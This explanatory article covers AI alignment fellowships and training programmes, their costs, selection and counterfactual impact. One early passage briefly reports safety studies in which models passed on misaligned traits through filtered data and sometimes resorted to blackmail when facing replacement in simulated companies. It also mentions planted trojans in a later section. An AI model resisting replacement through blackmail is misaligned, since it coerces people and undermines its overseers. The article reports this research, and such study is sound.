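# Research projects justified as training for future alignment researchers

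## Alignment research and the programmes that train people for it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check every step of their work. It is part of AI safety, which also covers security, policy and misuse. People who are still learning to do research carry out many alignment projects, often in training programmes that last a few months. Organisers, funders and mentors sometimes justify these projects more by the skills, judgment and contacts that participants gain than by the findings. This justification matters because the money and supervision spent on these projects could instead support research by experienced people.

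### What a trainee's project looks like

Many trainee projects are experiments on existing language models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a fellowship and has described several of its projects. In one, fellows had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers showed the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both had the same base model. In another project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Researchers call deliberate demonstrations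 of this kind "model organisms", by analogy with the mice and flies used in biology. Other fellows worked on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and released a method that partly traces the steps a model takes to reach an output. Anthropic chose these examples for a recruiting notice, so they are probably among the best work trainees produce.

The mentor, an experienced researcher who supervises the work, usually supplies the research question or a short list to choose from. MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in Berkeley and London, groups its mentors into streams, each with a shared research agenda. In one stream in MATS's *Summer 2026*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects at the start. Fellows try out the ideas for about a week, then state their preferences. From the second week,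 they work under the person who pitched their project, who makes the main decisions about its milestones.

Other mentors divide the choices differently. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, while a biosecurity mentor lets the fellow pick the problem within broad themes and declines to debug code. A fellow who is given a question gets less practice in finding one. MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. The lasting product is typically a paper, a preprint or an online post.

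### The full-time fellowships

An alignment fellowship is a programme of weeks or months in which trainees do a research project under a mentor. At MATS the main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who tracks progress and helps with planning. Fellows who do well can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a project can run for more than a year. In recent cohorts about 80 per cent of those who applied for an extension got one. MATS (2026) offers winter 2027 fellows in the technical tracks a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month.

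MATS has grown quickly, from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in summer 2022, its first full-scale cohort, to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 and 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to just over one. Supervision per fellow may not have risen in proportion, because some mentors now supervise projects jointly and a head count does not show how many hours each mentor gives.

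Admission to MATS takes months. Every applicant sits a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track then take a coding assessment of three to five hours, and may also be tested on what MATS and much of the field call research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, scoping projects and deciding what to try next. Mentors often add their own interviews and work tests. Because MATS screens some applicants for research taste, which a research fellowship might also develop, it is harder to tell afterwards whether alumni already had it or developed it during the programme.

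Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, host organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one with their mentors and then meet a mentor and a research manager every week. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists eleven mentors for empirical research, and Constellation (2026) advertises more than 25 for a separate stream on strategy and governance. Constellation expects many fellows to join participating organisations, so the fellowship also gives those organisations an extended period to assess possible recruits.

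Anthropic's fellowship began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces on questions that fit the company's research priorities, and they aim to produce a public output. Applicants do not need a doctorate, earlier papers or experience in machine learning.

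LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts trainees into teams of three or four under one supervisor, and each team writes an academic-style paper. Trainees spend the first week studying and criticising candidate projects before they state their preferences. The organisers argue that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that choosing between them is a research decision. The teams then have 12 weeks to write and submit the paper.

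### Part-time programmes and the doctorate

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs mentees with mentors for three months of part-time, remote work. SPAR does not require previous research experience, and many successful applicants have had none. Mentors choose their own mentees, give 2 to 10 hours a week and get help with their research in return. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, about 50 per cent more than the round before. About 58 dealt with alignment, evaluations and the control of AI systems, and about 45 with policy and governance. Many SPAR mentees are therefore not training for alignment research in the narrow sense.

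AI Safety Camp also runs online over three months, but it has project leads instead of mentors. It invites people with an idea and some research experience to propose a project, helps them improve the plan, and lets them select their own team. Leads must work at least 10 hours a week on the project. They can qualify with one year of a doctorate or an earlier research programme such as MATS or the camp itself, so a trainee can lead other trainees the following year.

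The doctorate is the oldest of these routes. A doctoral student spends roughly three to six years, depending on the country and subject, on original research under a university supervisor, usually with a stipend or salary. Each university department admits its own students, so there is no cohort size to compare with those of the other routes. The doctorate also overlaps with the fellowships. Some LASR alumni go on to do AI safety research in doctoral programmes, and SPAR looks for mentors with the research experience of a late doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Many MATS fellows already have research experience when they arrive, which makes this comparison more reasonable than the programme's length of a few months would suggest.

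| Route | Length and hours | Pay | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, full-time | $6,400 a month, with housing, meals and travel | 120 fellows (summer 2026) |
| Astra (Constellation) | about 5 months, full-time | $8,400 a month | more than 35 mentors across two streams |
| Anthropic Fellows (Anthropic) | 4 months, full-time | $3,850 a week in the US (May and July 2026 cohorts) | more than 200 fellows since early 2025 |
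| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time | £15,000 in total, with food and flights | teams of 3–4 |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | none | more than 130 projects (spring 2026) |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 months, about 10 hours a week | none for most participants | 27 projects (2026) |
| Doctorate | about 3–6 years | usually a stipend or salary | no common intake |

The camp's project count comes from Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*. SPAR's unpaid status comes from *Mentor*, a 2025 recruitment listing that describes SPAR as a volunteer programme.

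The programmes' costs differ even more than their pay. When AI Safety Camp raised money for its 2026 edition, the organisers put the cost of 25 projects at $40,000, or $1,600 per team. With stipends, they estimated $300,000 for 40 projects, or $7,500 each. A MATS fellow receives $19,200 over 12 weeks, not counting housing, food and computing. The camp is cheap largely because its participants are unpaid, and it can justify its funding by changing far fewer careers than a full-time fellowship must.

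### How many people take part

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring and training in the field, gives the best overall picture of the numbers. It puts the number of people expected to finish research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, and the acceptance rate at many of the programmes below 3 per cent. The acceptance rate rests on the author's own unpublished research, and both figures are best treated as estimates.

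SPAR is easier to enter. Kairos (2026), which runs it, reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 mentees. That implies an acceptance rate of a little over 8 per cent. A year earlier, SPAR (2025) had expected just over 200 mentees. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, for two years of work on SPAR, university groups, workshops and other programmes.

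A low acceptance rate is weak evidence of how good the successful applicants are. Kairos found that many of the additional applications were of lower quality, and that the number of strong ones had grown more slowly than the total. Selection is also imprecise. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and that staff with thousands of applications to read can spend very little time on each. Some of the people a fellowship rejects are probably as promising as some it accepts, yet many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for.

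MATS, Constellation and LASR Labs each report that at least three-quarters of the alumni they counted went on to work in the field, but these figures don't show how many would have done so anyway. Hiring managers have a lot to say about the separate question of whether AI safety needs this many new researchers.

### An older version of the argument

Long before anyone worked on AI alignment, people defended research on the grounds that it trained researchers. In 1965 the Wooldridge Committee questioned why the US National Institutes of Health should run its own laboratories, arguing that government should not do research that universities and other outside institutions were equipped to do. Alfred Gellhorn, a physician and scientist at Columbia University, defended the laboratories that year in a letter to *Science*. He stressed the value of research training for physicians and wrote that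 "this enlargement of manpower in the health-research sciences would be justification enough" (quoted in a footnote in Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019, *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*).

This is a strong claim because, if the added researchers were justification enough, the laboratories deserved their money even if the committee was right and universities could have made the same discoveries. A mentor or funder who defends a modest alignment project as good training makes the same kind of claim, though often a weaker one, in which training justifies the project only when added to its other benefits.

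Every version of the claim depends on what would have happened without the project or programme. Azoulay and colleagues open their study of an NIH training programme with a recollection from Anthony Fauci, who went through it as a young doctor and later directed one of the NIH's institutes. He supposed that without the programme he would probably have been practising medicine in New York. If he was right, the programme should be credited with the difference between that career and the one he had, which is less than everything he achieved.

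Nobody can observe what career a fellow would have had without the fellowship, and for current fellows it is hard even to guess. Astra and MATS are similar but may have different admission criteria, so one may accept an applicant whom the other rejects. Such a person might have done the second fellowship instead of the first, in which case the first programme's impact is only what it adds beyond the second.

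## What it means to justify a project by its training value

The training value of a project is the difference it makes to what its participants later contribute, compared with what they would have contributed without it. Direct value is what the project's findings, tools or datasets contribute to making AI safe, apart from any effect on the people who did the work. A project's worth is the sum of the two, less its cost:

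V = D + (ΔT₁ + ΔT₂ + … + ΔTₙ) − C

D is the direct value. ΔT₁ to ΔTₙ are the changes in each of the n trainees' later contributions. C is what the mentors, money and computing time would have produced elsewhere. Anyone deciding whether to start a project has to estimate all of these terms. They need a common unit, such as years of competent research. If V is above zero, the project is a better use of its resources than the alternative.

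The direct value depends on what other people are doing. If another team would have published the same finding a month later, the direct value is small, no matter how good the finding is.

Besides skill, ΔT includes contacts, credentials and better career choices if they change what a person goes on to do. *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, an essay by one of the camp's organisers, mentions a participant who thought they were not smart enough for AI safety research but decided to try it before giving up. It reports that this person is now a full-time researcher in the field. The most useful thing they got from the camp may have been evidence that they could do the work. ΔT can also be negative if a project keeps someone from an alternative that would have taught them more.

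The cost, C, includes lost value of both kinds. A mentor who takes on a trainee gives up hours of research and perhaps the chance to supervise someone else. C also includes any useful research the trainee would otherwise have done in that time. In the discussion of AI Safety Camp's fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a former participant defended the camp on the grounds that its C was low. They thought it had less impact than MATS and lower-quality projects, but guessed that it cost about a fiftieth as much. They compared it to an early educational programme.

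### Three claims and a worked example

Someone who defends a project as good training may mean that its training value is large, that its training value exceeds its direct value, or that the project is the best available way to get the training. Each can be true without the others. A weekend exercise that teaches a little and discovers nothing has more training value than direct value, but its training value is still small. A project that makes a major discovery may train its team very well and still have more direct value than training value. And a project can be excellent training even if its mentor could have offered a better one.

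Programmes usually claim that their training is worth more than their findings. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) covers a cohort of 60 trainees and 15 mentors. In the discussion that followed, the MATS team said it expected more impact from what trainees did later than from what they produced during the programme. The team was often excited about trainees' research mainly as a way for them to become better researchers. The AI Safety Camp organiser similarly ranks learning by doing first, contacts and new teams second, and direct outputs third. Teams there have only three months of part-time work, and they spend some of it getting to know each other. These are reasonable judgments about whole programmes, but they leave open whether any particular project was the best way to train the people who did it.

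Suppose that a mentor has time for one of two projects, which need the same hours, money and computing.

| | Direct value | Training value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Project B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Project A is worth 8, with 6 from training and 2 from findings, so it is fair to call it mainly a training project. Project B is worth 10, with 5 from each. If B is what the mentor gives up by choosing A, then C is 10 and V is −2. B's findings are worth 3 more than A's, while A's training is worth only 1 more than B's, so a mentor who calls a project mainly training still has a reason to care about what it finds.

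Real mentors do not have these numbers. They may have no idea which of two projects would help a trainee's work more in three years, and the MATS team has said that it is difficult to evaluate a trainee's research and career until 3 to 12 months after the programme. Direct value is hard to judge too, since researchers disagree about what good alignment research is. But a mentor can often tell that one question matters more than another, and when two projects look about equally instructive, the mentor should choose the one with the more important question.

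The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a formal procedure for judging training value. According to NIH's *Fellowship Reviewer Training*, a fellowship award is not a research award, and reviewers should consider how well the project and training plan meet the candidate's needs. Under NIH's *Evaluating Fellowship Applications Reviewer Guidance* (2025), applications with high training potential score 1 to 3, the best scores, and those with low training value score 7 to 9. Reviewers still look at the science. Bridges Lab's *F31 PAF Comparason* gives two wordings of the criteria for one type of NIH fellowship, one covering the project's rigour and feasibility and the other its scientific quality. Because they are scoring fellowships, these reviewers have an easier choice than an alignment mentor with a single free place, who has to decide how much training is worth one good finding.

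### The argument in five premises

The full case for doing a project because of its training value has five premises.

1. The project improves its trainees. This is false if they would have become equally good researchers anyway, for instance because the programme admitted people who were already on their way.
2. The improvement lasts and applies to important problems. This is false if the new skills fade, depend on a technique that the field abandons, or work only on problems that the mentor chose for being easy.
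3. The field gains when the trainees are better. This is false if they take posts that equally good people would have filled, if nobody has the money or supervisors to employ them, or if they use their skills on something other than safety.
4. The gain comes in time. This is false if AI systems take over the research, or the important decisions are already behind us, before the trainees are ready.
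5. No available project gives as much training with better findings. This is false if the mentor could have set a more important question that exercised the same skills.

Most of these premises can be partly true, and partial failures multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose a trainee would otherwise contribute 20 units over a career and a project raises this by a fifth, or 4 units. If only half of the improvement lasts and applies to important problems, 2 units remain. If half of that replaces what an equally good candidate would have done in the same post, 1 unit remains. If half of the rest comes too late, 0.5 units remain. A project can therefore lose most of its training value even if no premise is plainly false.

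Skills learnt in interpretability research can go out of date. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS, warns newcomers that the field has fads, which last a year or so before their limits become clear. He counts among them small refinements to sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret, and he includes some of his own papers in that criticism. When researchers moved on, a trainee who had learnt only how to refine those tools would have lost much of the benefit of the training, while one who had learnt to test a hypothesis against its rivals would have kept it.

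Evidence about a programme's alumni can support the claim that the programme improves people, but it does not show that one of its projects is better than another. A mentor who cites a high placement rate still has to explain why a trainee should do a particular project by comparing it with the others available.

Taken literally, the fifth premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Project A satisfies it because B gives slightly less training, but B is the better choice. The premise needs to rule out every available project with a higher total value, including those that offer slightly less training but much better findings.

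The word "available" also matters, because an important question that a trainee has almost no chance of answering in 12 weeks may have less expected direct value than a modest one. If B's findings would be worth 5 but the trainee has only a one-in-five chance of getting them, B's direct value is 1 and A's total is higher, 8 to 6. Mentors are well placed to make this comparison because they usually know what other projects they could offer and roughly what a trainee can finish.

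### Erasing the results, or losing the trainee

If a fault erased all of a project's results on the last day, including the code, the data and the draft paper, the training value and the cost would remain. If C is 4 for each of the projects in the example, A would still be worth 2 and B would still be worth 1. Either project would meet Gellhorn's standard for the NIH laboratories, because the training alone would justify it.

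Some exercises pass this test almost by design, because losing their results would hardly matter. Nanda advises beginners to spend two to four weeks on a series of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, without worrying about novelty or publication. At the end of each project, they should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. A beginner can do these projects without a mentor or much computing power.

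With a longer project, erasing the results would remove some of the training too. Nanda notes that researchers often don't understand what a project was about until they write it up, and may only then notice a missing experiment. Criticism from readers can teach them more, and a public paper helps them get hired. A fairer version of the test would let the trainee finish the paper and hear the criticism before the results disappear. Even then, the trainee would remember what the experiments showed, so some of the direct value would survive.

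A project can also pass the test and still be the wrong choice. The test ranks A above B, although B is the better project, because it leaves out what B does well.

Suppose that the results survive but the trainee leaves the field for good on the last day. With the same cost of 4, A has a value of −2 and B a value of 1. To account for how likely this is, let p be the probability that the trainee stays, and treat 6 and 5 as the training gains if they do. A is then worth 2 + 6p − 4, which is positive only if p is more than one-third. B is worth 5 + 5p − 4, which is positive whatever p is. A project with weak findings depends on its trainees staying in the field, so a mentor proposing one should have some idea of how many do.

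When a trainee leaves the field, some of the project's benefit usually remains. Teammates keep what they learnt from the person who left. A trainee who discovers within three months that research doesn't suit them may avoid several years in the wrong career, and an organisation may avoid a poor hire. The former camp participant described the worst case as people finding that they dislike one type of AI safety research, which need not mean leaving the field.

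### Whether training and findings compete

In practice, a project's direct value and training value affect each other, but the formula adds them as if a mentor could change one without changing the other.

A project's training value and its research output sometimes conflict. Some MATS mentors play down research outputs and encourage trainees to change direction often, to help them develop better judgment about what to work on. As a reader pointed out in the discussion of the 2023 cohort, a trainee given a ready-made project can produce impressive work without learning to form ideas.

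AI Safety Camp made a trade of this kind when it changed its format. In most of the early camps, participants brainstormed ideas together and then formed teams. This was hard to coordinate, and some teams agreed only superficially on what they wanted to do. Since the eighth camp, leads have brought the plans, so teams start with a clear direction, and the camp has been able to grow. The organiser thinks participants lost something when they stopped helping to create the ideas, but that the change was worth it. Some leads have let their teams help decide what to do despite the organiser's warnings, and the organiser would like to see more of this from leads who can manage it.

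Better projects may also teach more. Each plan at the camp includes an intended output and an account of how it would help. The organiser insists that every project aim for real impact, as much for the sake of learning as for the outputs, and thinks people acquire some of the tacit knowledge needed in AI safety only by trying to achieve something. This seems especially true of research judgment, because a trainee whose answer nobody needs gets little practice in deciding whether an answer is good enough to use. Nanda likewise tells beginners to start research quickly, because a project shows them what they don't know and gives them a reason to learn it.

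The stage of training probably explains much of the difference. Nanda tells complete beginners to ignore the importance of their projects at first and concentrate on skills that give quick feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments. After three or four weeks, he wants them to become more ambitious and choose projects more carefully. He recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and moving on after each unless the project looks truly promising. On this view, a throwaway project makes sense in someone's first month but is much harder to defend as the main project of a 12-week fellowship, especially for a fellow who already has research experience.

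Nanda and the camp organiser are both drawing on experience, and neither compared similar trainees who worked on more and less important questions. If they are right, projects like A are rarer than the example suggests, because a mentor who improves the question may also improve the training. If B's trainees had learned as much from their more important question as A's trainees did from theirs, B would have come out ahead, 11 to 8.

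### Learning elsewhere first

A mentor also has to consider that a trainee could learn useful skills without doing an alignment project at all. Richard Ngo and Lukas Finnveden discussed this alternative in January 2021, in the comments on Ngo's essay about his early career. Ngo had been very keen to join an AI safety group as soon as he graduated, and he spent two years as a research engineer on DeepMind's safety team.

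Ngo (2021), in *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism*, concluded that most people in his position would do about as much good by first spending one or two years in research engineering elsewhere. His reasons were that the learning curve is steep and that inexperienced employees are expensive to supervise. In the formula's terms, an outside job might supply much of the same ΔT while another employer bears the cost.

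Finnveden asked whether Ngo would then have missed something important. Ngo had expected the field to make much more sense from the inside, but found unresolved questions and some mistakes in its foundations. He also found that detailed engineering work did not suit him, and left to study the philosophy of machine learning. Finnveden wondered whether Ngo would have learned as much about himself in an ordinary engineering job, or done equally good philosophical work outside office hours.

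Ngo agreed that he would have been significantly worse off without the safety job, but partly credited luck, since he had not taken it intending to become a philosopher. Finnveden replied that the luck was still some evidence. Careers are unpredictable, so building up one skill may be a less reliable plan than it seems, compared with working where you come across a lot of information and ideas about what you care about. Ngo accepted this but pointed out that AI safety was short of mentors. Someone who learns machine learning elsewhere leaves a mentor free to help another person and builds a wider network. He conceded that "similar expected value" was a bit too strong, "but not that much".

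Finnveden and Ngo agreed on most of the facts, but Finnveden was mainly concerned with what the trainee gains and Ngo with the burden of supervision. Their remaining disagreement depends on how much of the useful training is specific to alignment. A person can learn to debug an experiment at many companies, but is less likely to learn there which assumptions of alignment research are shaky. Training someone on an alignment project is therefore easier to justify when the project exercises judgment about alignment than when it mostly involves general engineering.

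Learning elsewhere can also be slow. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo said he had learnt some useful things during several years of a philosophy doctorate, but had done almost all of his best work on the side, for example in internships. He thought he had missed several years of more valuable work and learning. Each of these accounts describes one person's career, and Ngo himself warned that advice of this kind fits the adviser's experience too closely.

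### The Center for AI Safety's estimates

In July 2023 researchers published a set of cost-effectiveness models that they had built for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and supports new researchers. The models are a serious attempt to put numbers on the terms above. The one for students, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability who is at peak productivity and will stay in AI. The work has to be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The modellers scale other work up or down from there:

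QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) q(t) dt

Here, s is the value of the person's role relative to a research scientist's, and a is their ability. The functions inside the integral are the amount of research labour at time t, its relevance, the person's productivity relative to their peak, the discount for later work, and the probability that they are still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

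In a simple example, a programme spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in two years and could then work until year 60. The programme moves their future research from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness. Without discounts, each student adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

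The full model has many more assumptions. It values a professor at 10 research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student at a tenth of a research scientist. It also values research a year from now at 20 per cent less than research today, on the grounds that early work has more influence on a growing field.

With these assumptions, $50,000 in stipends for undergraduate researchers produces 17 QARYs, or 340 per million dollars. For comparison, paying a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. If the scientist is the alternative, the stipend money could have bought 8.4 QARYs, so V is about 8.6. A $330,000 summer course that CAIS used to run produces 6.4 QARYs, while the same money spent on the scientist would produce about 55. Whether training is worth more than paying for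 research directly in this model therefore depends on the programme.

The comparison has gaps in both its costs and its benefits. The published costs don't separate out the time researchers spend supervising students, which may be the scarcest input. The modellers also estimated that funding a doctoral student for five years yields 8.7 QARYs for $250,000. But they assumed that the benefit stops when the funding does, so their estimate includes no training value.

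The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. The estimate for stipends fell from 18,000 QARYs per million dollars to 340 after adjustments for productivity, people leaving AI and time. The modellers say that switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change the final answer by three orders of magnitude. One reader of the code found that ability was set to one throughout, and asked where the tenfold ability assumed for the talented scientist came from.

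The companion model, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), estimates that a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, produces 150 QARYs, nearly twice as many as the scientist's year of work. The estimate assumes that the event very slightly shifts the later research of many attendees, including professors, whom the model values at 10 scientists each. A small error in the assumed shift would change the total a lot.

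The modellers called their analysis a starting point for discussion and described most of the assumptions as second-hand guesses made after a brief moment of thought. They warned that the models might leave out important factors, such as the ways programmes affect each other, and should support decisions but not determine them. They estimated how a programme changed the relevance of people's research by asking practitioners for their views and adjusting the answers for consistency, which they called "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter". They recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control group.

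## Training effects and selection effects in fellowship outcomes

A fellowship's alumni can do well partly because the programme changed them (the training effect) and partly because it admitted people who would have done well anyway (the selection effect).

Statisticians express the difference by giving every applicant two possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome is whether a person works in AI safety two years after applying. Y(1) is what happens if the programme admits the person, and Y(0) is what happens if it doesn't, with 1 for working in the field and 0 for not. Only one of the two ever occurs. If E stands for an average, A for the admitted applicants and R for the rejected ones, then:

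E[Y(1) | A] − E[Y(0) | R] = (E[Y(1) | A] − E[Y(0) | A]) + (E[Y(0) | A] − E[Y(0) | R])

The left side is the gap between alumni and rejected applicants, which anyone can measure by following both groups. The first term on the right is the training effect on the people admitted, and the second is the selection effect, the difference between the groups that would have existed anyway. Both terms contain E[Y(0) | A], the unobservable rate at which fellows would have entered the field without the fellowship.

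Suppose that 80 per cent of a fellowship's alumni work in the field, that 65 per cent of all its alumni would have done so without the fellowship, and that 40 per cent of rejected applicants do. The gap between alumni and rejected applicants is 40 points, of which 15 are the training effect and 25 the selection effect. In a cohort of 100, 80 alumni work in the field, but only 15 of them do so because of the fellowship. If each place costs $30,000, the fellowship spends $37,500 for each alumnus in the field and $200,000 for each additional one. If 78 per cent of the alumni would have entered the field anyway, the published rate would still be 80 per cent, but each additional person would have cost $1.5 million.

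Counting careers is also an imperfect way to measure training. A fellow who would have joined the field anyway, but who becomes a much better researcher, adds nothing to the 15 points, although the training may have been very valuable. The 15 points do include anyone who got a job because the fellowship's name impressed an employer, whether or not they had learnt much.

### What the programmes have counted

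MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent. The rate for all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if no non-respondents were in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but 78 per cent may be too high because alumni who have left the field have less reason to reply.

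By coincidence, 78 per cent also said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is the survey's closest approximation to a counterfactual, but it is weak evidence about careers. "Possibly" is easy to agree to, and MATS pooled it with "probably". The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Ten per cent said that MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

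The stipend in summer 2023 was $4,800 a month, and 30 per cent of the alumni said they would have taken part unpaid. MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the following winter because of alumni feedback. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, thinks the 30 per cent figure may be the survey's most significant finding. She argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people keen enough to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have gone into alignment research anyway.

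That is a reasonable inference about whether they would have joined the field, but a weaker one about how much they learnt. Someone who expected to gain nothing from the mentors or the other fellows would be unlikely to give up ten weeks for free. The fellowship could have greatly improved the ability of that 30 per cent while having little effect on their choice of career.

A few alumni reported losses, which placement rates never include. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their machine learning job. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure the change was for the better.

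In a later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 alumni how the programme had helped them. They most often mentioned greater research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three can all advance a career without making anyone a better researcher. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

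Even when every fellow is counted, the placement rate depends on what qualifies as working in the field. Five months after the spring 2024 extension, which had 36 scholars, MATS found 61 per cent working full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent doing some safety-related work. The placement rate is therefore 61 per cent if only full-time work counts, or 83 per cent if any safety-related work does.

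The largest collection of alumni careers, compiled outside the programmes, is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay estimated that about 80 per cent of the alumni were still in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye what counted as AI safety, and calls the estimate directional. He also included only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field may be less inclined to mention it. The dataset must be later than January 2024, the date Thomas-Walters gives, because Clay found 218 people from MATS, which had taken in only about 220 by that winter.

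Clay's more reliable finding is that 21.5 per cent of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship. If one of them gets a job in the field, two programmes can both count it. The safety lab Apollo Research is a similar case. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads it, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. The organisers of AI Safety Camp list two Apollo founders and four Apollo employees among the camp's alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, but a funder who adds up their achievements will count Apollo twice.

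### Attempts to estimate the counterfactual

Some organisations have tried to work out how many of their alumni would have entered the field anyway. Kairos searched its records for past participants, had an AI agent look up their current jobs, and checked the results by hand. It found about 80 people working full-time at organisations it considers core to AI safety. It did not say how many participants it started from, so readers cannot calculate a rate to compare with those of other programmes.

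Kairos believes that it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of these careers. It notes that its programmes reach people early, that many of the 80 had no contact with any other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. Early contact does make a change of direction more plausible than it would be for a MATS fellow with several papers. But someone who had no contact with other programmes may still have been reading about AI risk for years, and differences between the two surveys also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime. Kairos also says that many recent applicants became interested because of events in the news.

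Figures from a course run by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online, show the size of this problem. For *2022 AI alignment course impact*, staff looked up all 342 participants, which avoided the problem of survey non-response. They estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when the course accepted them and that 123 were doing so later. BlueDot attributed only about 20 of the 105 moves into the field to the course. It thought that the other 85 people were already heading that way and that the course had sped them up. At £440 a student, the course cost about £1,400 for each person who moved and about £7,500 for each person who moved because of it.

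Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, did a similar exercise for AI Safety Camp. They traced 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts. But only 21 had first published in the area after the camp, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

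The camp's estimated conversion rate was 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. In a survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal, which is a higher rate, but only about a tenth of all participants replied. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the rate falls to 1.6 per cent.

Holton and Yagudin calculated a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, based on about 100 participants a year and a proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The lower figure pairs the smallest budget with the lowest conversion rate, and the higher figure pairs the largest budget with the highest rate. Considering every combination of budget and conversion rate widens the range to $6,000 to $60,000. None of these figures includes the participants' unpaid time.

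The step from 21 people to 8 is the weakest part of the method, because prior research experience is a poor guide to what people would have done without the camp. An experienced machine learning researcher might have turned to safety only because of the camp, and a beginner might already have been moving into the field. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp draws people who are already interested in safety. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's two directors are camp alumni. Holton, who investigated independently, expected almost no real changes of direction and was surprised to find several clear ones.

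### The audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters reviewed the results that 17 AI safety talent programmes had published. The programmes included MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, Astra, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic fellowship, as well as introductory courses and policy fellowships. She used AI to search for the material and checked every figure against the programmes' own pages.

| Evidence published | Programmes, out of 17 |
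|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had asked their participants about it. MATS is among the more open programmes and publishes a response rate. LASR Labs gives its 90 per cent placement rate only in recruitment posts, and Talos, a policy fellowship, gives its 70 per cent only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published a report on its results. Thomas-Walters does not blame individual programmes, which are mostly young, short of staff and run by people with no training in evaluation.

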